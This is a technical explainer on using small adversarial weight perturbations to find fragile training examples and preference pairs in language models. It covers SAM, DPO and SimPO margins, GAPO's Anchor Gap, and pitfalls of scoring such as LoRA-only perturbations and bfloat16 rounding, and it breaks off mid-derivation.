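# Using small adversarial weight changes to find fragile training examples in language models

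## What perturbing a model's weights can show about a training example

A language model computes its outputs from a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A weight perturbation is a small, temporary change to a model's weights, made to see how this affects its outputs. Researchers first used perturbations to train models that tolerate them. More recently, some have used them to examine the training data. They shift the weights slightly in a harmful direction and look for the examples on which the model gets worse fastest.

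A preference pair, a common kind of training data for chat models, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. Suppose one pair's prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and the rejected response gives a wrong time. Another pair's prompt asks for help with a cover letter, and the preferred response is better mostly because it is longer. The model makes the preferred response more probable by the same margin in both pairs, say 0.40 (the numbers here are invented). A very small change to all the weights then lowers the egg pair's margin to 0.38 and the cover-letter pair's to 0.03. A slightly larger change in the same direction would make the rejected cover-letter response the more probable one. The original margins alone would not show this difference between the pairs.

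### Weights, loss, gradient and radius

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets in the training data. For ordinary text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and an ordinary training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

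The radius, written $\rho$, is the maximum length of a perturbation. Length usually means the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the weights. A common default is 0.05. Spread evenly over a model with eight billion weights, a perturbation of that length would change each weight by less than a millionth. Actual perturbations are uneven because they change the weights with large gradient entries most.

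### The worst nearby weights

The method behind most of this work is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced for image models. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

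The inner part is the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Sharpness is that loss minus the current loss, $\max L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)$, and measures how much a small weight change can raise the loss. A model with low sharpness is called flat.

Nobody can search every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so Foret and colleagues approximate. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, which gives $L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient at $w$. The first term does not depend on $\epsilon$, so only the product $\epsilon^\top g$ matters. That product equals the length of $\epsilon$ times the length of $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when $\epsilon$ uses its full allowance $\rho$ and points exactly along $g$:

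$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

If a model has two weights and a gradient of (3, 4), the gradient's length is 5. A radius of $\rho = 0.05$ then gives a perturbation of (0.03, 0.04), which should raise the loss by about 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The perturbation always has length $\rho$, whatever the gradient's size, so the predicted rise is $\rho$ times the gradient's length. This is why *Bi-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) can describe SAM as ordinary training with a penalty on that length.

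The one-step solution is only one point inside the allowed region, so the rise measured there is a lower bound on the true sharpness. The sign of the perturbation depends on the quantity being damaged. The perturbation follows the gradient when the aim is to increase a loss and runs against it when the aim is to decrease a margin.

A training step with SAM goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of examples, run the model on them and backpropagate (work backwards through the network) to get the gradient of the batch's average loss.
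2. Compute $\hat\epsilon$ from that gradient and add it to the weights.
3. Run the same batch through the shifted model and backpropagate again to get the gradient there.
4. Put the original weights back, and update them with the second gradient.

The forward pass and backpropagation take up nearly all the computation in training, and SAM does both twice for each update. Foret and colleagues therefore let their comparison runs without SAM train for up to twice as many passes over the data. Liu and colleagues add that SAM needs memory for an extra copy of the weights. The four steps only approximate the gradient of the SAM objective. Because $\hat\epsilon$ depends on $w$, the exact gradient has another term involving second derivatives, which Foret and colleagues drop. When they included it in an initial experiment, the results got worse, and they did not explain why.

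Several groups have reduced the overhead of perturbing the weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) computed the perturbation from a quarter of the batch, which made training only about 25% slower than usual. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) perturb only the model's output layer, which adds almost no overhead. Liu and colleagues put the perturbation in a small add-on module and train it alongside the main one, so that a single backward pass serves both.

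Step 1 uses the average loss of the batch, so the same weight shift applies to every example in it. This is a shared perturbation. A per-example perturbation uses a separate worst-case shift for each example, which requires a separate gradient for each. Published formulas can be unclear about which kind is meant. Foret and colleagues put the maximum outside the average over examples, while Luo and colleagues put it inside, which, read literally, defines a per-example perturbation. Foret and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, in which they split batches into groups of $m$ examples and gave each group its own perturbation. They found that a small image model tended to generalise better when trained with smaller groups.

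### From flat minima to language models

The idea that flat solutions are good is much older than SAM. Foret and colleagues trace it to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1995 and 1997. The intuition is that the loss surface for new data resembles the one for the training data, but slightly shifted. A small shift raises the loss only a little at the bottom of a wide valley, but can raise it a lot in a narrow one. Researchers still dispute whether flatness predicts how well a model does on new data.

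Researchers began using worst-case weight changes in training while working on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier err. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on such images, but the classifier overfits badly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a classifier that was right on 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The gap widened in the second half of training, as the loss became more sensitive to small weight changes.

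The remedy was to perturb both the images and the weights. The method alters each image to raise the loss on that image as much as possible, then shifts the weights to raise the loss on the whole batch as much as possible. It takes the training step from the shifted weights and then removes the shift. Altering an image affects the loss on that example only, whereas altering the weights affects the loss on all of them. The paper also limits the weight change in each layer to a fixed fraction of the overall magnitude of that layer's weights. One reason is that weights differ in scale from layer to layer. The other is that in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so an absolute distance between weights has no fixed meaning.

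Even there, flatness alone was not enough. Of the training methods that the 2020 paper compared, stopping early gave the flattest loss around the weights but not the best accuracy on attacked test images, because the model had not yet learned enough. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributed the gain from weight perturbation mainly to less overfitting, and found that large perturbations made classifiers less robust to attack. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) analysed how weight changes affect the margin between pairs of classes. This is close to the example of two pairs that opens this section, but in a simpler kind of network.

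SAM followed about half a year after the 2020 paper and aimed to improve ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the test error of one well-tuned network from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and tested on clean images. With 40% of the labels corrupted, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy and SAM reached 93.4%. With 80% corrupted, ordinary training reached 26.2% and SAM reached 77.9%. Training against weight perturbations therefore limited the harm from wrong labels, but it did not identify which labels were wrong.

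Bahri and colleagues brought SAM to language models in 2021. They used it to fine-tune T5, a family of text models with 77 million to 3 billion weights, and scores rose at every size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 250-million-weight model went from 75.3 to 78.5 and the largest from 87.2 to 89.1. They ran each experiment only once, and the models are small by present standards. Luo and colleagues have since applied SAM to preference training with DPO, a method the next part explains, and describe their work as the first to do so.

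All of this relies on averages over examples. But step 3 of a SAM update already computes each example's loss at the shifted weights. Comparing that loss with the same example's loss at the original weights measures how much the shift affects that example.

### Preference pairs and their margins

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that a judge preferred, and the response $y_l$ that the judge rejected. The usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that a judge picks $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference in rewards into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

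Earlier systems trained a separate model to predict the reward and then used reinforcement learning to raise it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both stages. In their method, DPO, the reward is implicit in the language model itself: it is a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the model makes a response than a frozen reference copy does, usually the model as it was before preference training. The loss is

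$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the DPO margin.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference. Their reward is the response's average log-probability per token, which is close to what matters when the model generates text. The margin and the loss become

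$$M = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_w(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_w(y_l\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta M - \gamma)\right]$$

with $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response. The constant $\gamma$ is a target: it keeps up the pressure on a pair until the preferred response leads by a clear amount. Dividing by length matters because a long response has a low total probability merely for being long.

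The DPO and SimPO margins can have opposite signs for the same pair in the same model. Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens, with a total log-probability of −24 under the model and −30 under the reference, while the rejected one has 10 tokens, with −10 and −11. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5, which ranks the preferred response higher. The SimPO margin is −1.2 − (−1.0) = −0.2, which ranks it lower. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, ranking by average log-probability matched the ranking by DPO reward on only about half of the training pairs. A claim that a pair has a small margin is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which margin.

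The two definitions are more similar than they look when used to measure fragility. The reference model stays frozen while the weights change, so its terms cancel in the difference between the old and new DPO margins. Apart from the factor $\beta$, the only remaining difference is that SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. If a weight change lowers the total log-probability of that 20-token response by 2 and doesn't change that of the rejected response, the DPO margin falls by 0.2 and the SimPO margin falls by 0.1. The SimPO margin would also have fallen by 0.2 if the response had been half as long.

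### What makes an example fragile

A fragile example is a training example whose loss or preference margin worsens strongly under a small weight perturbation. Some papers call such examples brittle or vulnerable. For a perturbation $\epsilon$ and example $i$, the measure is either the rise in loss or the fall in margin:

$$\ell_i(w+\epsilon) - \ell_i(w) \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_i(w) - M_i(w+\epsilon)$$

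"Strongly" has no natural threshold, so in practice an example is fragile relative to others given the same test, in the same model and at the same radius.

Fragility differs from high loss. Loss measures how poorly the model fits an example at its current weights, while fragility measures how quickly that fit worsens as the weights change. An example can therefore have a high loss that stays the same when the weights change. The two pairs in the opening case have equal margins, and hence equal losses under SimPO, but very different stability. This difference is the starting point for GAPO, the method Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) present in *Learning Where It Matters*. They point out that a pair with a low margin may be a hard but informative example, or its margin may rest on a labelling error or a mere difference in length. Margin-based losses can produce a large update in either case.

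Measuring fragility by the rise in loss confuses fragile examples with high-loss ones. The loss of a preference pair is steep where the margin is negative and almost flat where it is large, so the same fall in margin can raise the loss by very different amounts. With the plain logistic loss, a fall from 5 to 4 adds about 0.01, and a fall from −1 to −2 adds about 0.81. The second pair therefore looks about seventy times as fragile as the first, even though both margins fell by the same amount. Anyone who finds that the fragile examples in a dataset are mostly the high-loss ones should check whether the choice of measure produced the result.

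Sensitivity to weight changes is separate from sensitivity to the prompt. Rewording a question changes only that input, while perturbing the weights changes the model that processes every prompt. A pair may keep its margin through a dozen paraphrases but lose it under a small weight change, or the reverse. Work on image classifiers gives some reason not to use one sensitivity to measure the other. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* concludes that once weight changes exceed a certain size, robustness to them comes at the expense of robustness to altered inputs.

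Fragility measures how a change in the model affects an example, whereas influence measures how the trained model differs from one trained without the example. If a dataset holds a hundred copies of one pair, removing a single copy barely changes the model, so each copy has little influence, but the pair's margin may be as fragile as any other. One can also measure fragility on a pair that the model never trained on, which by definition had no influence.

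### Less weight or more

Once a developer has found the fragile examples, they can change how much those examples count in training, but published methods differ on whether to give them more weight or less. GAPO gives them less. It computes one shared perturbation per batch and shrinks the update from each pair according to how far the perturbation lowers that pair's margin. The rationale is that a preference so easily weakened is a poor basis for a large change to the model. Other methods give fragile examples more weight. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) gives examples whose gradients change fastest more influence over the perturbation that the model is then trained to withstand, and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) trains more on the safety examples that the model tends to forget during later fine-tuning.

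Both policies can be reasonable, because examples can be fragile for different reasons. If the cover-letter pair has its labels reversed, or if the judge rewarded only length, then extra training on it teaches the model a mistake. But a fragile pair could also be a correct refusal of a dangerous request, of a kind that appears only a few times in the data. Its small weight in training may be why the model learned it so insecurely, and reducing that weight further would make the problem worse. A developer cannot tell which situation applies from the size of the fall in margin alone.

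## Scoring each example: direction, size and scope of the perturbation

A developer can score every example in a dataset for fragility in six steps.

1. Choose the quantity to watch. For ordinary text this is each example's loss. For preference pairs the margin is better, because the loss exaggerates the falls of pairs whose margin is already negative.
2. Run the model on a batch, record the quantity for each example, and choose a direction for the shift. The usual choice takes one backward pass: along the gradient of the batch's average loss, or against the gradient of its average margin.
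3. Save a copy of the weights, then add the perturbation, scaled to length $\rho$.
4. Run the same examples through the shifted model.
5. Subtract, to get the change in each example.
6. Copy the saved weights back before starting the next batch.

Scoring does not train the model, so it needs no gradient at the shifted weights. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per batch, one backward pass fewer than a SAM update.

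### The Anchor Gap

The best-developed score for preference pairs comes from GAPO, which computes it during training to decide how much each pair should count. Cho and colleagues take SimPO's margin, written $M_i$ for pair $i$, average it over a batch $\mathcal{B}$ and compute the gradient $g_{\mathcal{B}}$ of that average. Dividing the gradient by its own length gives a direction of length 1, $v = g_{\mathcal{B}}/\|g_{\mathcal{B}}\|_2$. The shifted model, which they call the anchor, has weights $w - \rho v$. The Anchor Gap is the fall in a pair's margin between the current model and the anchor:

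$$\Gamma_i = M_i(w) - M_i(w - \rho v)$$

A negative gap is possible. It means that a shift chosen to hurt the batch on average has helped this pair.

A Taylor expansion shows what the gap consists of. Over a short distance along $-v$, the margin is

$$M_i(w-\rho v) = M_i(w) - \rho\,\nabla M_i^\top v + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,v^\top H_i v + O(\rho^3)$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. Subtract this from $M_i(w)$, and write the product $\nabla M_i^\top v$ as the length of the pair's gradient times the cosine of its angle with $v$:

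$$\Gamma_i = \rho\,\|\nabla M_i\|_2\,\alpha_i - \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\kappa_i + O(\rho^3)$$

The gradient size $\|\nabla M_i\|_2$ is the fastest rate at which any weight change can move this pair's margin. The alignment $\alpha_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the batch direction and the pair's own worst direction. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the shift raises the pair's margin. The curvature $\kappa_i = v^\top H_i v$ measures how the margin's slope changes along the batch direction. For a pair with gradient size 2 and alignment 0.5, a radius of 0.05 gives a first-order fall of 0.05. A curvature of 8 reduces the fall to 0.04, and a curvature of −8 increases it to 0.06.

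If the batch holds a single pair, then $v$ is that pair's own gradient direction, and the alignment is exactly 1. The gap becomes $\rho\|\nabla M_i\|_2 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}\kappa_i$, with the curvature $\kappa_i$ now taken along that gradient, and no other pair affects the score. At a small radius the curvature term hardly matters, so a developer could measure gradient lengths and skip the perturbation.

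### Shared and per-example directions

Take a model with two weights and three preference pairs, whose margin gradients are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). Their average is (1, 1), so the shared perturbation moves both weights down by equal amounts. With $\rho = 0.05$ and no curvature, the falls in margin are:

| Margin gradient | Gradient size | Alignment with the batch | Fall under the shared perturbation | Fall under the pair's own perturbation |
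|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.71 | 0.106 | 0.150 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.32 | 0.035 | 0.112 |

The second and third pairs swap ranks between the per-example and shared perturbations. The third pair's margin is steeper than the second's, but mostly in a direction that the batch average does not share. The per-example ranking is the right one for testing whether any weight change of this size would greatly lower a pair's margin. If the question is whether a change that lowers the batch's average margin also lowers that pair's, the shared ranking is the right one.

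The average fall is 0.071 under the shared perturbation and 0.111 under separate ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* states the general rule that the average of the examples' separate worst-case losses is at least as large as the worst-case average loss under a shared perturbation, because each example can have its own perturbation.

A score under a shared perturbation also depends on which other examples are in the batch. If the third pair shares a batch with only the second, their gradients average to (0, 1.5), and the third pair's fall is 0.100 instead of 0.035, even though the pair, the model and the radius are the same. To avoid this when ranking a whole dataset, one can compute a single gradient from a large sample and use it for every batch. This is valid because the weights stay fixed during scoring. During training the weights change, and the direction changes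 from step to step. *EMASAM*, a variant of SAM from August 2026, gets a steadier direction from the difference between the current weights and a moving average of past weights, though it presents this mainly as a way to save a backward pass. This direction is not guaranteed to be the worst one for the margins.

Developers can unintentionally use the per-group version, which uses a separate direction for every $m$ examples. Systems that split a batch across several GPUs usually compute the perturbation separately on each one to reduce communication (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*). The same scoring code can therefore give different scores on two GPUs and on eight.

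Group size also changes the general level of the scores. Luo, Harandi and colleagues prove that, under a common assumption about how gradients are distributed, the expected length of a group's average gradient grows as the group shrinks, because fewer differences cancel out. To first order, the average fall is $\rho$ times that length, so smaller groups produce larger scores from the same pairs. The scores also depend on which examples are grouped together. *VASSO* (2025) gives a small example in which one way of pairing the data makes the sharpness objective zero everywhere. In its simulations of noisy batch gradients, the resulting directions scatter over the whole sphere when the noise is large, and they capture little of the true sharpness.

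A developer can also use a single shared direction but give some examples more weight when computing it. *FairSAM* (2025) does this for image classifiers, where each example's weight depends on its group (demographic or other) and its sharpness.

Random directions take the least compute because they need no gradient, but they don't measure sensitivity to the worst-case shift. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For seven billion weights that is about 0.000012, so a random shift moves a margin, to first order, about 80,000 times less than the worst shift of the same length. Random noise becomes informative at larger sizes, where it mostly measures average curvature. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* uses it to estimate how fast each example's gradient changes.

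| Direction | What the score measures | Passes to score $N$ examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sensitivity to undirected noise | 2 forward |
| Shared | Harm from the shift that most damages the batch average | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Per group of $m$ | Harm from the shift that most damages the group average | $2N/m$ forward, $N/m$ backward, on $m$ examples each |
| Per example | Harm from the example's own worst shift | $2N$ forward, $N$ backward, on one example each |

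The last three rows require similar amounts of total arithmetic, because a pass over one example takes far less work than a pass over $N$. They differ in how efficiently a GPU can run them. Each perturbation needs its own version of all the weights, so the groups must run one after another or on separate copies of the model.

### GAPO's checks and ablations

Cho and colleagues tested whether the shared direction, which takes less compute, ranks pairs in roughly the same order as separate directions would. They used 1,984 preference pairs, in 31 batches, and a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that they had trained with GAPO. For each pair they computed the first-order fall in $M_i$ under the shared direction, $\rho\|\nabla M_i\|_2\,\alpha_i$, and under the pair's own direction, $\rho\|\nabla M_i\|_2$.

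The alignment was positive for 99.4% of the pairs, but its median was only 0.084, so for a typical pair the shared shift does about a twelfth of the damage that the pair's own worst shift would do. The two scores still ranked the pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.909 and an overlap of 86.1% between their top fifths. Cho and colleagues attribute this agreement to gradient size, which appears in both scores and varies more from pair to pair than alignment does.

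Cho and colleagues computed both scores at one checkpoint, using formulas that omit the curvature term, and did not run the per-example perturbations. Each pair also helps set the direction used to score it. The batches averaged 64 pairs. If 64 gradients had equal lengths and were all at right angles to one another, each would still have an alignment of $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ with their average, because it is part of that average. The measured median is lower. If the gradients were still at right angles but differed in length, the longer ones would contribute more to the average, and within a batch the shared score would rank the pairs exactly by gradient size. High agreement between the rankings could therefore arise even if the pairs had no direction in common. Scoring each pair with a direction computed from other pairs would remove this effect.

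Cho and colleagues also varied the radius, the number of pairs per perturbation and the part of the model they perturbed. They judged each setting by the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the model that GAPO then trained. On this benchmark, an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate is only indirect evidence of how well the scores pick out bad pairs.

| Model | Radius 0.025 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.075 | Radius 0.10 |
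|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.9% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 20.8% | 23.7% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

SimPO, which uses no perturbation, reached 34.8% on the Mistral model and 20.3% on the Llama model. All four radii improved the Mistral score, but the Llama score gained little except at 0.05. There is only one result per setting, so part of this narrow peak may be chance. Cho and colleagues do not claim that 0.05 suits other models or datasets.

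They report win rates on Mistral of 35.7% with one pair per perturbation, 37.2% with four, 38.7% with eight and 36.5% with sixteen. They conclude that a moderately shared direction is a better probe than one tailored to each pair. They may be right, but changing the number of pairs also changes the size of the gaps. With one pair, the alignment is 1, so the gaps at the same radius are much larger than with eight, and GAPO's weights depend on the size of the gap as well as on the ranking. A fairer test would adjust the radius to keep the average gap the same. The 86.1% overlap in the ranking check also may not hold for groups of eight, because that check used batches of 64, which are larger than any group in this ablation.

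When GAPO weighted pairs by perturbing only the output layer of the Llama model, it scored 20.7%, against 23.7% when it perturbed the full model and 20.3% for SimPO. The output layer alone recovered little of the benefit, which suggests that much of the fragility lies in earlier layers. Perturbing only that layer may still work well for flattening the loss in training.

### Perturbing only part of the model

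Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Only $A$ and $B$ have gradients, so it is natural to perturb only those. The change this makes to the full weight matrix is

$$(B+\epsilon_B)(A+\epsilon_A) - BA = B\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B A + \epsilon_B\epsilon_A$$

The last term is negligible. Liu and colleagues measured it in a small T5 model, and it was more than ten thousand times smaller than the others. Every column of the first term is a combination of the columns of $B$, and every row of the second term is a combination of the rows of $A$. If the matrices have rank 8, the perturbation is limited to combinations of eight columns or eight rows, while the weight matrix may have thousands of each.

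Perturbing only the LoRA weights limits what a score can detect. Liu and colleagues trained the T5 model with SAM on its LoRA weights alone. The loss was very flat when they perturbed those weights but still rose sharply when they perturbed the full set. Similarly, a preference pair that looks stable under a LoRA perturbation may be fragile in the full model. The problem is worst at the start of fine-tuning. LoRA normally begins with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so the first term vanishes and the perturbation is confined to a random subspace set by $A$. The radius also changes meaning, because a shift of length 0.05 in $A$ and $B$ changes the full matrix by an amount that depends on how large $A$ and $B$ are.

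Bi-LoRA, Liu and colleagues' method, holds the perturbation in a second low-rank add-on module, $B_2A_2$. Each step moves this module up the gradient of the loss and the main module down it, and scales the second module back if its length exceeds $\rho$. The perturbation is still low-rank, but its possible directions no longer depend on the main module. A developer could score examples by comparing the model's outputs with the second module on and off. But the module builds up over many batches, so the scores would measure the effect of a slowly changing direction rather than the worst direction for the current batch.

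Another way to save computation is to perturb only some layers. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly choose layers at each step, favouring those with large gradients, and skip the gradient calculation for the rest in both the perturbation and the update. On their large language model, each step used 21% of the parameters on average. Across their experiments, training took up to 25.8% less time than with ordinary SAM, with similar or better results.

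Choosing layers at random is awkward for scoring, because examples in different batches would be scored with different parts of the model perturbed. It would be better to choose the layers once and use them for every example. The published algorithm scales the perturbation to length $\rho$, the radius, in each active layer separately, so with 16 active layers the total length is $4\rho$. A radius of 0.05 in this method therefore corresponds to 0.20 in one that scales the whole perturbation at once.

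### Checking that the perturbation worked

A developer can catch most mistakes by comparing the measured change in the batch's average margin with the predicted change. To first order, the average margin should fall by $\rho$ times the length of the batch gradient, $\rho\|g_{\mathcal{B}}\|_2$. In the three-pair example this is 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.071, which is also the average of 0.106, 0.071 and 0.035. Both numbers are available during scoring, so a developer can print them for the first few batches. If the margin rises by the expected amount, the perturbation has the wrong sign. If the numbers differ in size, the likely causes are dropout, too large a radius or rounding.

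Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network on every forward pass. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) counts it among commonly used random weight perturbations. If dropout stays on during scoring, the two passes use different random networks, so the difference between them includes noise unrelated to the chosen shift. Averages over a large batch may still look reasonable while individual scores are mostly noise. Running the procedure with $\rho = 0$ exposes the problem, because every example's change should then be zero, apart from tiny numerical differences.

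Too large a radius makes the expansion inaccurate. Halving $\rho$ halves the first-order term and quarters the curvature term, so if the measured fall does not roughly halve, curvature contributes substantially. One more forward pass, at the opposite shift $w + \rho v$, separates the two terms. Half the difference between the margins at the two shifted points is the first-order term, and half their sum, minus the original margin, is the curvature term. This works for individual pairs as well as for the average.

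A large radius also means that the gradient may no longer be the worst direction, since it is the steepest only close to the starting point. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around an image classifier during training and found the highest nearby point well to one side of the gradient. They prove that if the loss is roughly quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, then at a large enough distance, moving along the gradient measured after one SAM step leads to a higher loss than moving equally far along the original gradient. Their method, XSAM, tests several directions in the plane of the two gradients and takes the one with the highest loss. It repeats the search only occasionally, so training an image classifier for 200 passes over its data took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40. A scoring run could use the same search, but a smaller radius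 is simpler if the aim is just to rank examples.

### Rounding

If the measured fall is close to zero but the predicted one isn't, rounding has probably erased the perturbation. Developers commonly store and run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) estimates that it keeps about 2.4 decimal digits. For a weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring bfloat16 values are $2^{e-7}$ apart, a rule that *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses to detect which weights training has changed. Near 0.02, the spacing is about $1.2\times10^{-4}$.

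A typical perturbation changes most weights by far less than the spacing of this grid. A radius of 0.05 spread evenly over seven billion weights changes each one by $0.05/\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about $6\times10^{-7}$. Ordinary rounding discards any change smaller than half the spacing, which is about $6\times10^{-5}$ for weights near 0.02, a hundred times larger. Real perturbations are uneven, but rounding may still discard most of the changes. Even if the whole perturbation fell on one weight in every ten thousand, each of those weights would change by only about $6\times10^{-5}$, just short of the threshold. The surviving changes are in very small weights and in weights with exceptionally large gradients, so the model shifts in a different direction from the one the developer computed.

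Weight changes this small can have a large effect if rounding doesn't erase them. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied reinforcement learning in which the training program keeps precise 32-bit weights (float32) and a bfloat16 copy generates the text. At their learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the typical weight change was about the size just calculated. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4–0.5% of the copy's weights changed at each step. On 64 logic puzzles, a single training step raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the model ran in float32, while the bfloat16 copy was still at 19% after three steps.

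The standard remedy in training is to store the weights in float32 and convert them to bfloat16 for the calculations. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, recommends this for models that control robots. Small updates add up in the float32 weights until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 values. A scoring perturbation can't add up this way, because the developer applies it once and then removes it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that the conversion to bfloat16 can erase a one-step update even when the float32 weights contain it. The forward passes for scoring should therefore run in float32. The log-probabilities should be in float32 too, because bfloat16 values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so a fall in margin of 0.005 could vanish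 or look larger than it is.

If float32 does not fit in memory, an alternative is stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close each neighbouring value is, so that the result is correct on average. Gao and Gao use it for the copy that generates text. In scoring, it would preserve the intended shift on average but add random noise. The developer would need to repeat the scoring with different random draws to see how much the ranks change.

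The precision a program uses is easy to misjudge. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes a common setup that loads a model in bfloat16 and keeps no float32 copy. Singh first judged from the code that one robot model trained safely in float32, then ran the program and found 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights in bfloat16. Singh also tested directly for lost changes by saving the weights, applying the change, and counting how many stored values stayed the same. The same test works for scoring, where it should use the weights in the precision of the forward pass and check for exact equality. *The Path Not Taken* shows that a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ would treat weights of $10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ as equal, although about 134 bfloat16 steps separate them.

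Rounding can also interfere with restoring the weights. GAPO's published pseudocode adds the perturbation and later subtracts it, but in limited precision this does not always recover the original weight. The spacing between representable numbers doubles at each power of two, so a weight that the perturbation pushes across one of these boundaries can return to a neighboring value instead. These errors can build up over thousands of batches, so that later examples are scored on a slightly different model than earlier ones. Restoring the weights from a saved copy avoids this but takes extra memory.

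## Giving fragile preference pairs less weight

GAPO (Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization) uses the Anchor Gap to set how much each preference pair counts in training. It shifts the model's weights only to measure the gaps, then restores them before taking the training step.

### The loss and the pair weights

Cho and colleagues put the gap into the logistic loss that SimPO applies to the margin:

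$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\beta\,\Gamma_i-\gamma),\qquad \Gamma_i = M_i(w)-\mathrm{sg}\big[M_i(w-\rho v)\big]$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that backpropagation treats the shifted model's margin as a constant. Each training step first scores the batch with a shared perturbation, as described in the previous section. It then puts the gaps into the loss, backpropagates only through the margins at the original weights, and updates the model.

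The stop-gradient is essential because pairs with larger gaps have a lower loss. If gradients flowed through both margins, training could reduce the loss by making pairs more fragile. The stop-gradient freezes the shifted model's margin, so each update pushes only toward a higher margin for each pair at the current weights, and training recomputes the gaps at the next step. The loss is also a poor gauge of progress, since a batch of fragile pairs has a lower loss than a batch of stable ones.

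The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and here $z=\beta\Gamma_i-\gamma$, whose gradient is $\beta\nabla M_i$. The gradient of the loss is therefore

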